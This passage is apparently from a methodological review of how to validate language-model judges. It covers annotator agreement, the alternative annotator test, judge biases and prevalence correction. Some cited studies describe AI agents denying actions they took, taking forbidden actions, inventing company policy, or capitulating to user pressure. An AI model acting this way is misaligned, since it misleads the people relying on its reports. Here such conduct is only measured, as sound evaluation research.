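3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. These are their "advantage probabilities".
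4. Test whether the judge's advantage probability is higher than the annotator's minus a margin, called epsilon. The margin reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.10 when they are crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the "winning rate", the share of annotators against whom the judge passed. The judge passes overall if this is at least one half.

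Suppose three annotators label a transcript "yes", "yes" and "no", and the judge says "yes". If we set aside the third annotator, the judge matches both of the others and the third annotator matches neither, so the judge scores higher. If we set aside the first annotator, the other two disagree, and any label matches exactly one of them. With three annotators and a yes-or-no label, the judge and the annotator we set aside can get different scores only on transcripts where the other two agree.

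The test has advantages over a cut-off for kappa, because it compares the judge with what human annotators achieve on the same task and scores both against the same reference labels. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on two of the datasets no model passed without examples in its prompt.

However, the result depends heavily on the margin, epsilon. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when epsilon was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The test can also pass a useless judge when a behaviour is rare. Suppose three experts label 100 transcripts without error, and ten have the behaviour. A program that always answers "no" ties with each expert on 90 transcripts and loses on ten, so its advantage probability is 0.90 and the expert's is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than the recommended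 margin of 0.20, so the program passes against all three experts.

Something similar happened in one of the ten datasets, where people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency and Mistral's scores were similarly lopsided. Mistral was the only model to do well on consistency, although the correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.12 across the dataset. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the items when labels are this unbalanced.

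The test also uses the annotators' majority vote as its standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always predicts this vote achieves a perfect advantage probability. A judge therefore loses on items where it is right and most annotators are wrong.

Most studies that use the test are small. For *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks. On one task the judge passed against only two of the three students, which was enough to pass the test, and the paper concludes that its judges "can reliably substitute for human annotation" in those settings. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators, but each rated only ten pairs. That was too few to test the judge against any individual annotator, so the paper reported the average advantage probability instead of the winning rate.

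*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such data. This version repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and compares agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha. By default, with three labels per item, the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so the program that always answers "no" in the example above would fail. Among 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each judge.

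### When the verdict depends on whose labels count

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) gives the clearest example of how the choice of human labels can reverse the result. It put 60 models through conversations in which a user keeps pressing for something the model shouldn't give, such as a doctor's note for an illness the user never had. Six language-model judges and three people then labelled how each model held its position or gave it up, using 17 codes such as naming the user's feelings or warning of consequences. The people agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.46 on 50 transcripts, and the judges at 0.66.

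On the original human labels, four of the six judges passed the alternative annotator test against all three people. Parikh then adjudicated the human labels, comparing each person's labels with the judges' and settling the differences by one set of written rules. Parikh accepted 113 marks and rejected 73, and agreement among the people rose to 0.79. On the adjudicated labels, none of the six judges passed alone, although their majority vote still passed against two of the three people.

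The judges' labels were the same in both tests. After adjudication, each human annotator's labels predicted the other two annotators' labels much better, so a judge had to do better to match a human annotator.

The adjudicated labels behind the second result are a poor basis for saying how well the judges agree with people. As Parikh acknowledges, the 0.79 largely measures how consistently one person applied one set of rules. The three sets of labels were no longer independent, but the test that compares the judge with each person assumes they are. The adjudication also relied on the judges, since 112 of the 113 marks that Parikh accepted had been proposed by at least three of them.

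Parikh offers one piece of evidence that adjudication improved the labels. After Parikh's adjudication, agreement between Parikh's labels and the second person's rose from 0.33 to 0.83 on naming feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 on warnings. The second person began coding after the adjudication and never saw the judges' labels, so the rise makes it less likely that Parikh merely copied the judges. However, Parikh also trained the second person, and the training could have passed on Parikh's revised reading of the codes.

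Researchers who adjudicate disagreements should publish both the raw and the adjudicated labels. The raw labels show how well annotators agree when they work alone, and the adjudicated labels are a better reference if the adjudicator is competent and hasn't seen the judge's answers.

### When a majority of annotators is wrong

Majority votes remove errors that annotators make independently, but not errors they share. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 crowd workers to assess messages and other actions that AI agents took on a user's behalf. The workers marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted information the task needed. The researchers then carefully labelled 60 responses themselves and compared their labels with the crowd's majority.

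| | Crowd workers with each other | Crowd majority with the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Omissions | 0.12 | 0.39 |

A judge that reproduced the researchers' omission labels exactly would have a Cohen's kappa of only 0.39 against the crowd majority. A paper that used the majority label as its reference would report "fair" agreement for this judge.

Tamber and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.12 largely to the rarity of omissions, which annotators marked in only 16.5% of responses. Rarity does lower kappa, but agreement was poor by other measures too. Two workers labelling at random at that rate would agree on 72% of responses, and these workers agreed on 76%. When one worker marked an omission, another marked one in the same response only about 27% of the time. The paper also gives a better explanation, which is that the workers saw the two responses but not the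 agent's long record of tool calls or its stored memories. They mostly noticed an omission in one response when the other included the missing information.

We can learn more about majority votes from the leak labels. If workers who agree with one another at 0.56 made independent errors, a majority of three would agree with the truth at about 0.91. The actual majority agreed with the researchers at only 0.62, and chance variation in a sample of 60 is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Either the workers shared some misreadings, or they and the researchers had different ideas of what counts as a leak. Adding more workers per response would not fix either problem.

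The crowd's labels were still useful. Four judges' agreement with the researchers on omissions averaged 0.29 when the judges saw no human labels, and 0.37 when they could read the crowd's labels and comments on the other response in the pair.

### Can a judge that matches human agreement replace people?

Papers often argue that a judge can label the remaining data because it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a judge that checked responses for rule violations as roughly as consistent with people as people are. The judge agreed with six annotators at 0.71, within 0.05 of their agreement with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* cites a similar result to support using its judges at scale.

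The formula partly supports this argument. If errors are independent and phi between the judge and a person equals phi between two equally accurate people, the judge is as accurate as either of them. A judge with a kappa of 0.40 can meet this standard when people also agree with each other at 0.40. Rejecting it for falling below 0.60 would make little sense if the alternative were to pay another person of the same ability.

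For a fair comparison with how well humans agree with each other, a judge should be compared with individual annotators, as in *EUDAIMONIA*. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* instead compared its judge with labels combined from five experts, which are easier to match than one expert's labels. On one score the judge reached 0.82 against the combined labels, while pairs of experts reached 0.82 to 0.91 against each other. The judge only matched the bottom of the human range, even with the easier reference, so it was probably less accurate than the average expert.

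Matching one person may also be too low a standard. Two people who agree with each other at a kappa of 0.40 each agree with the truth at only 0.63, which is why researchers use several annotators and take the majority label. A judge as accurate as one annotator could replace one member of the panel, but replacing the whole panel with it would make the labels worse. Running the same judge several times wouldn't fix this if it repeated its mistakes.

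A judge can match the experts' level of agreement and still favour one label. In the check by Erata and colleagues, the judge's kappas were higher than the two experts' kappa with each other, but the judge named variable frequency, the most common label, as the main strategy in 24 of the 50 traces, while the experts named it in 16 and 21. Different people tend to have different biases, which partly cancel out across a team, whereas a single judge applies the same bias to every transcript. Erata and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their main conclusions on the solver's records of which variables the model chose, rather than on the judge's labels.

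The less people agree with each other, the easier it is for a judge to match their level of agreement. If a vague codebook reduced human agreement to 0.20, a judge could qualify with 0.20. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when people agree at 0.20 or more, because below that there may be no shared signal for a judge to preserve. Even 0.20 is a low minimum, since it implies that each person agrees with the truth at only 0.45.

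So human-level agreement is a reason to consider using the judge as one annotator among several. Before replacing people altogether, researchers should also check how often the judge contradicts labels that people agree on, and whether it uses each label at about the same rate as people do. The judge of claim outcomes would have failed the first check.

### Why annotators disagree

The right response to a low kappa between human annotators depends on its cause. Unclear codebooks usually produce disagreement at particular boundaries between labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, annotators disagreed over neighbouring degrees of revision, and merging them raised agreement. The traces in *Learning How to Cube* often mention several strategies, so two careful annotators can agree on everything in a trace and still choose different main labels. Letting annotators mark every strategy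 that applies would probably raise agreement more than hiring better annotators.

Parikh's data contain both clear and unclear codes. Each person agreed with the judges' majority at about 0.90 on the code for models that give up a fact and concede the point. On the code for models that hold their position by citing their own rules or nature as an AI, the three people marked two, six and no transcripts out of the same 50. Rewriting definitions can improve agreement. Six judges' agreement with Parikh on whether a model held its position was 0.84 to 0.91 with the final codebook, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 with rules written before anyone had read the transcripts. Researchers have to check such gains against human labels, because a further revision of the codebook made the judges agree more with each other but no more with any of the human annotators.

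Careless annotators, by contrast, tend to disagree with everyone, on easy and hard transcripts alike. Tamber and colleagues looked for rushed work and poor written explanations, and removed all the labels of annotators they confirmed were unreliable. The formula fits this case best, because careless errors are mostly independent. A majority vote removes many of them, and it's reasonable to conclude that a judge with a kappa of 0.40 is better than it looks.

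Other disagreements remain even when the codebook is clear and everyone is careful. In one of Parikh's conversations, a user who is leaving nursing school in the final semester to run an online shop asks the model to be happy for them. Most current models warn the user twice and then apologise for doing so. Under the codebook, the apology counts as giving in, but Parikh notes that many readers would find it reasonable. Tamber and colleagues likewise suggest that differences between people's views of privacy may be part of the problem rather than noise to average away.

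In such cases phi(judge, truth) has no single truth to refer to, so dividing 0.40 by a ceiling gives a meaningless number. Adjudication selects one person's norm rather than finding the right answer. Researchers can state that norm, as Parikh does by writing down which position the model should keep in each conversation, so that the label records only whether the model kept it. Otherwise they can report the distribution of annotators' answers. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their standard test while misrepresenting a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately within each group whose view matters.

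## How consistent labels can measure the wrong behaviour

A judge's labels can be consistent and still be wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used a judge to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run gave 190 "correct" verdicts, 10 "retracted" and no "incorrect", although the researchers had read transcripts in which the model answered wrongly. Their software searched each verdict for the word "correct", which also occurs inside "incorrect", so it recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". Repeating the run would have given much the same labels.

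Reliability means that a label stays the same when the same judge or another rater assigns it again. Validity means that the label matches the behaviour it names. Kappa is direct evidence of reliability, but it is evidence of validity only if the other rater identifies the behaviour well.

### Asking the same judge again

Giving a judge the same item repeatedly shows how much its labels vary at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. The disagreement was concentrated in some questions. Each judge was perfectly consistent on at least eight questions but went against its majority more than 20% of the time on eight others.

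Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output, cut the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect. Two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 comparisons.

These figures probably overstate the instability of a typical transcript judge. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the changes may reflect position rather than chance. Both judges came from the same company.

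Researchers can reduce random variation by running a judge several times and taking the majority label. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority label from 50 runs. But the majority label from 50 runs can still be wrong. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested repeated votes on pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. A small Qwen model mostly repeated the same mistakes. It chose the right answer 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, which is still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

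### What a second judge or a person adds

A second judge can reveal the first judge's quirks, and a person can reveal mistakes that both judges make. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) made all three comparisons on one set of labels. The study ran AI agents in a simulated bank, and two judges from different model families labelled about 3,100 conversations for whether the agent misrepresented what it had done. The judges could see the agent's actions as well as its messages.

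When Huyut reran the judges on 311 conversations, they reproduced at least 99.4% of their labels. The two judges agreed on 98.4% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.84. Huyut then labelled 100 conversations without seeing the judges' labels. The judges' kappas with Huyut were 0.81 and 0.92 on whether the agent had denied an action it took, but at most 0.09 on whether it had otherwise misled the customer about the status of a request. Huyut dropped the second label. Its rarity may have lowered its kappa, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

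Language model judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students and three language models rate GPT-5.4's reasoning about 22 human rights cases. The models were consistent with each other but only weakly aligned with the students, which measuring agreement between the models alone would not have shown.

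The averages matched better than the individual ratings. The students and the models ranked the three prompts that Raina and colleagues tested in the same order for how thorough the reasoning was. With only three prompts, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the models could replace the students even for comparing prompts.

Agreement with a human annotator is the strongest of these checks, but it can't show that the labels are valid if the annotator and the judge both follow a codebook that defines the wrong behaviour.

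### When reports of errors counted as hallucinations

A preprint from June 2026 reported that a team of AI agents made more false statements, or hallucinations, when each agent could read everything its teammates wrote, with the rate rising from 0.492 to 0.658. Its author interpreted the rise as errors spreading between agents, but has since withdrawn that interpretation. The original outputs no longer exist, so Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-scored outputs from a later, unpublished version of the experiment.

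In the main task, a planner, a booking agent and an adviser prepared a trip. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination. The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, received one output at a time along with six true facts, such as the destination and the dates, and flagged each fact that any statement in the output contradicted. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but that the task was to visit Barcelona, the judge could flag the destination, even though the planner had caught the error.

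Three new judges from different companies re-scored 1,832 outputs, labelling each fact by whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, asserted the correct value or left the fact out. The table shows the share of facts given each label by a majority of the judges, for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| | No messages between agents | Agents read all outputs | Change |
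|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: contradicted | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges: asserted or attributed | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges: attributed only | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges: asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The apparent increase in hallucinations came from agents attributing a wrong value to another source. The change in errors that agents asserted themselves was close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to +0.004. When the planner and the adviser could read the booking agent's messages, 49 of their 50 outputs attributed the wrong destination to another source, and the other gave the correct destination.

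Agreement between judges would not have exposed this problem. When Rodrigues counted both assertions and attributions, the new judges' majority agreed with the original judge at a kappa of 0.71. When only assertions counted, each new judge agreed with the original at 0.36 to 0.41, while the three new judges agreed with each other at 0.76. The kappa near 0.40 arose because the judges were measuring different things, and neither measurement was especially noisy.

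A larger sample wouldn't have helped either, because the original judge made more false alarms in the condition under study, where agents read each other's messages and so had more errors to report.

No person has checked the new labels from the re-scoring yet, and the result rests on only ten trials in which the agents read each other's outputs. For a human check, Rodrigues selected 120 outputs, containing 720 facts in total, for an annotator other than the author to label without using a language model. If the annotator and the judges' majority agree on asserted errors at a kappa of at least 0.60, the paper may describe the judges' score as checked against a human.

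Rodrigues ran 40 new trials per condition in November 2026, with Claude models as judges. The rate of asserted errors fell by 0.051 when both judges had to agree on an error, but rose by 0.016 when one judge's label was enough. So reading teammates' messages may still spread a few errors. The 0.016 increase is small compared with the original 0.265, and the broader lesson about the codebook doesn't depend on it.

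### Agreeing on a failure but not on its cause

Judges can also agree that something went wrong without agreeing on why. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied "state drift", in which an agent is shown the current facts but acts on an outdated or incomplete version. They had DeepSeek-V4 label each failure twice, first for whether it was drift and then for the mechanism behind it.

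| Source of the failures | Number | Agreement on drift | Kappa on drift | Kappa on mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping tasks | 179 | 91.6% | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Search tasks | 110 | 72.7% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Questions about past conversations | 36 | 77.8% | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The kappa of 0.67 can't be right for a yes-or-no label, because two raters who agree on 77.8% of cases can reach a kappa of at most 0.58. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with DeepSeek on the 36 conversation failures with a kappa of 0.37. By kappa, agreement on drift was therefore moderate at best, though two of the table's values come from samples where one label may have dominated.

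The judge was not even consistent with itself when labelling the mechanism. Fan and colleagues don't report percentage agreement for mechanisms, so rarity could again explain part of this inconsistency, but the transcripts often don't show what the mechanism was. In one case, a user described two fish tanks at length and mentioned a third only once, and the agent counted two tanks. The transcript shows which tank the agent left out, but readers could blame the brief mention, a counting mistake or something else. Fan and colleagues therefore built test conversations in which they controlled the cause of the trap.

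They also had two people label 12 of the failures. The judge labelled six of these as drift, while one annotator found drift in one case and the other in three. In five cases, both annotators chose the same label, and it differed from the judge's. For example, when the agent answered with a person's name instead of a date, the judge called it drift and the annotators called it an answer of the wrong type.

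The sample was deliberately hard, since the judges had disputed half of the 12 cases, so it can't show how much the judge overcounts drift in general. Fan and colleagues treat the judge's rates as upper bounds. Twelve cases are thin evidence for that, although both annotators differed from the judge in the same direction. In a separate exercise, the annotators described six failures in their own words before seeing the categories, and all their descriptions fitted them. This supports the set of categories but is little evidence of how often each occurs.

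Fan and colleagues counted drift in the conversation failures only when both DeepSeek and GPT-4o found it. DeepSeek found it in 23 of the 36 failures, GPT-4o in 20, and both in 16. The 16 still include any false alarms that the two judges share.

### Where systematic errors come from

Some judges respond more to a text's wording than to its content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that assess whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed whether the claim was justified, with people confirming the direction of the change. At a comparable level of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. They were better at noticing edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more confident.

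Researchers need both tests because a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass the first and fail the second. For Rodrigues's experiment, they could reword an output that reports a teammate's mention of Lisbon, which should not change the label. They could then edit the output so that the planner books Lisbon, which should change the label.

Comparing a judge with human labels may not reveal a bias towards surface features if those features also predict the human labels. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only features such as length and formatting. These matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets of paired answers, where random choice would match about half. A judge could therefore beat chance on these datasets without assessing quality.

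Judges may favour longer answers. Yang and colleagues found that harmless filler text swayed their smallest judge on 55% of items and the MiniMax models on about 13%. Long transcripts are also harder for judges to follow. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people about specific violations by coding agents but struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action across a long log.

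*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that takes restaurant orders. The judge caught problems visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, but missed errors in customers' carts. It flagged nothing in one batch of 100 test rounds, where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Length is probably not the only reason, because the judge's codebook covered the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalisation, and may not have included some of the defects.

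A judge and a person who lack the same context can agree on the wrong label. In Huyut's simulated bank, software had sometimes checked the customer's identity before the agent started. Neither the first judge prompt nor the first human coding sheet showed this, so an agent that truthfully mentioned the check could appear to be making it up. Huyut added the information and corrected nine human labels. The judges' kappas with Huyut on false claims of having acted were then 0.75 and 0.90. The bank's manual also required agents to use a vague phrase about certain transfers. The judges often labelled this phrase as misleading, and Huyut excluded those labels.

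Judges may also prefer text from their own model or a related one. This preference is hard to separate from others, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, but it had also written one answer in each pair. Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own writing could explain part of the result.

A transcript may not show enough to support a label about intent or character. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings by people and LLM judges on 300 samples of model behaviour. The ratings had a correlation of 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. A model that accepts a user's correction may be deferring or may have found the correction convincing, and the text can look the same in both cases.

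In 26% of the conversations where an agent broke a rule, both judges in Huyut's study found that it denied the action it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a loan agreement after the deadline and then told the customer that it couldn't. In several of these cases, the agent had written its list of actions first and then corrected its date calculation partway through the message to the customer, so a mistake explains the false message better than an intention to deceive. Researchers can check the label "denied an action it took" against the record of actions, but to apply the label "lied" they would need to know what the agent was trying to do.

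### Estimating these errors with Skewed Score

When researchers suspect a particular bias, they can estimate its size with a regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a method developed at AISI that analyses judge and human labels together. A simple version for yes-or-no labels is:

log-odds of "yes" = baseline + judge effect + system effect + judge-by-system effect

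The odds of "yes" are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The judge effect measures whether the judge answers "yes" more often than people do. The system effect measures whether one AI system shows the behaviour more often than the other. The last term measures whether the difference between the two systems is larger or smaller in the judge's labels than in people's labels.

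Suppose people find deception in 20% of transcripts from each of two systems, while the judge finds it in 20% from system A and 36% from system B. For system B, the odds of a deception label are 0.25 from people and 0.56 from the judge, a ratio of 2.25. The judge effect and the system effect are both zero, and the judge-by-system effect is the logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. Someone who looked only at the judge's labels would wrongly conclude that system B is more deceptive.

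Researchers can add other terms in the same way. One term estimates length bias by letting the effect of transcript length differ between judges and people, and a term for each task shows whether a judge does worse on particular tasks. Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect and can pool information across raters when each has labelled only a few items.

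The method can also show whether low agreement comes from random errors or from a consistent difference. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest that the scores are useless. The regression showed that the judges consistently gave lower scores than the human raters but mostly did not disagree with them about particular questions. Once Dubois and colleagues removed the average differences between raters, alpha rose substantially. Researchers could correct a consistent difference like this much more easily than random errors.

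All the data in the paper are simulated, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in real judges. The method is also less precise when people label only a small subset of the transcripts. With 50 human-labelled transcripts per system, the 0.81 in the example above would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 2.1, though the interval would usually be narrower if the calculation accounted for people and the judge labelling the same transcripts.

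The regression also treats the human labels as the standard. In Rodrigues's experiment, it could have shown that the judge overcounted errors when agents read each other's messages, but only if people had labelled what the agents asserted. If people had followed the original codebook, their labels would have had the same bias, and the regression would have shown little error in the judge's labels.

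### Reading the disagreements

To find out why a judge and a person disagree, researchers have to read the transcripts. This is easier if both worked from the same definitions, as they did in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026). Researchers should also read some transcripts on which the two agree, since a missing fact can mislead both raters.

Sometimes the judge's and the annotator's readings are both reasonable, and the codebook needs another rule. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that looked at basic information about some files but never opened the sensitive content. The judge labelled the agent's handling of the content as safe, while the human annotator marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent never had to protect anything. Researchers who want to know how often agents protect sensitive data should probably adopt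 the annotator's reading, because the judge's reading gives agents credit for protecting data they never opened.

If one label covers two behaviours that matter differently, it is better to split it, as Rodrigues did with asserted and attributed errors. Adding "use careful judgement" to the original prompt would not have specified which of the two to count.

When raters lack information they need, they should be shown it. Huyut's identity check is one example of such information, and records of an agent's actions are often another. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used such records to check the judge's claims that agents had taken unnecessary or forbidden actions, and confirmed more than 89% of those claims. The records couldn't show whether an agent had invented a company policy, so people had to check those labels.

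Researchers who correct human labels at this stage should review the labels on every transcript affected by the missing information. If they revisit only the cases where the judge disagreed, they will raise agreement even when the judge is no better.

When people still can't assign a label consistently after these changes, researchers should drop it or find another way to measure the behaviour. Huyut dropped the label for misleading statements about a request's status. Fan and colleagues kept their question about mechanisms but answered it with controlled test conversations instead of a judge's explanations.

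After any of these changes, researchers need new human labels to check the judge. The old labels may not fit the new definition. For example, a person who recorded that an output contradicted a fact did not record whether the output asserted the error or reported it. Even if the definition stays the same, a new prompt can cause new mistakes. When Rodrigues tried reworded prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one prompt produced at least one unreadable label in 442 of 648 replies, mostly because the replies hit a length limit. The analysis counted the missing labels as "no error". Researchers would also have to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again before using them to correct the rates it reports.

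## Estimating how common a behaviour is from imperfect labels

Judge C flags 40% of transcripts when only 20% contain the behaviour. Researchers can correct the 40% to 20% if they know how often the judge misses the behaviour and how often it flags transcripts without it. But they have to estimate those error rates from the transcripts that humans also labelled, and with a judge this weak, the corrected rate can be less certain than a rate calculated from the human labels alone.

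### From the judge rate to the prevalence

A judge's positive labels include transcripts with the behaviour that it catches and transcripts without it that it flags by mistake, so:

judge rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

For judge C this is 0.84 × 0.20 + 0.29 × 0.80 = 0.168 + 0.232 = 0.40. Solving the equation for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (judge rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

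The corrected estimate for judge C is 0.11 / 0.55, or 20%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out the algebra. Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 0 when a judge flags transcripts with the behaviour as often as those without it, and the judge's rate then contains no information about the prevalence.

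The uncorrected rate is too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. False positives and false negatives cancel at a prevalence of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 64% for judge C. For judge B it is 10%, the same as the prevalence in the earlier example, so judge B's rate was exactly right there. If the behaviour occurred in 30% of transcripts, judge B's rate would be 18%, and if it occurred in 2%, the rate would be about 7%. A judge's rate can therefore match the human rate in one dataset and be badly wrong in another where the prevalence is different.

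The correction can also give impossible values. Judge C would flag 29% of transcripts even if none had the behaviour, so if it flagged only 25% of a dataset, the corrected rate would be −7%. Researchers usually report such a result as zero. The negative rate may be due to sampling error, or the judge's specificity may be higher on these transcripts than on the human-labelled subset.

A judge rate of zero is a particular problem, as in one batch in *Catching One in Five*. If the judge raises no false alarms, the formula then gives a prevalence of zero, however low the judge's sensitivity. The paper also estimates that if such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be 29% to 56%. It presents this as an illustration because it measured sensitivity across types of defect, while the judge rate counts individual turns of conversation, and the correction needs both in the same unit.

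### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for sampling error in the judge rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Each contributes one term:

- judge rate: judge rate × (1 − judge rate) / number of transcripts judged
- specificity: (1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of human negatives
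- sensitivity: prevalence² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of human positives

The standard error is the square root of their sum, divided by J.

Suppose judge C labels 10,000 transcripts and people label 100, of which 20 have the behaviour and 80 don't. The three variance terms are 0.00002, 0.00165 and 0.00027. The standard error is √0.00194 / 0.55, or 0.080, which gives the corrected rate of 20% a margin of ±16 percentage points. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, which widens the margin here to about ±17 points.

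The uncorrected rate has a much smaller margin of error, only ±1 point with 10,000 transcripts, but its interval is centred on about 40% and excludes the true value. Judging more transcripts would narrow that interval and would barely narrow the corrected one, because about 85% of the corrected rate's variance comes from measuring the judge's specificity on only 80 transcripts that the annotators labelled negative.

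Researchers who apply the correction can still understate the uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that several common intervals treat sensitivity and specificity as known. For judge C, such an interval would be 20% ± 2 points. Rogan and Gladen's original interval allows for estimated error rates, but it is known to perform poorly.

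If people labelled a random sample of 100 transcripts and found the behaviour in 20, their labels alone would give an estimate of 20% ± 8 points. The corrected estimate uses the same 100 labels and 10,000 judge labels, but its margin is twice as wide.

This follows from a general rule. With a random human subset and a very large number of judged transcripts, the formula simplifies to:

standard error of the corrected rate = standard error of the human labels alone × √(1/phi² − 1)

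Phi, the correlation between the two sets of labels, is 0.45 for judge C. The correction gives a better estimate than using the human labels directly only if phi is above 0.71. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent threshold for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both must exceed about 85%, even when the behaviour occurs in half of the transcripts, so judge A, at 70%, would never meet the threshold. When phi is 0.40, a hundred human labels used for the correction give an estimate only as precise as 19 used directly.

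Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. The 95% intervals for six models were reliable, containing the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Choosing the mix of positives and negatives to label by hand can reduce the variance of the estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten transcripts of each type first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label. For judge C, their rule gives about two negatives per positive. But the rule assumes an accurate judge, and for judge C the variance is lowest at about five negatives per positive, which is close to the ratio in a random sample.

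Estimating how common a rare label is requires a large human-labelled subset, even with an accurate judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a judge with these error rates called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%. With two fewer false alarms among the 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected rate would be 4.6%, and with two more it would be zero. The study accounted for this uncertainty in its intervals by resampling both the error rates and the reviewed papers.

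### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores what they show directly about the prevalence. Prediction-powered inference uses both. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's rate on the full dataset and adds the average error that people found in the human subset:

estimate = judge rate in full dataset + (human rate − judge rate) in human subset

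Suppose judge C flags 40% of the full dataset. In the 100 transcripts that people also labelled, it flags 40 and people find the behaviour in 20, so it overestimates by 20 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 40% − 20% = 20%, with a margin of ±9 points. This is much narrower than ±16, but still slightly wider than the margin from the human labels alone.

A weighted version fixes this by relying less on a weak judge:

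estimate = human rate + weight × (judge rate in full dataset − judge rate in human subset)

A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. When the full dataset is much larger than the human subset, the best weight is the share of flagged transcripts that have the behaviour minus the share of unflagged transcripts that have it. For judge C this is 42% − 5%, or 0.37. Suppose the random human subset happens to contain too many suspicious transcripts, so the judge flags 46% of it but only 40% of the full dataset, and people find the behaviour in 24% of the subset. The estimate corrected for this imbalance is 24% + 0.37 × (40% − 46%), or about 22%.

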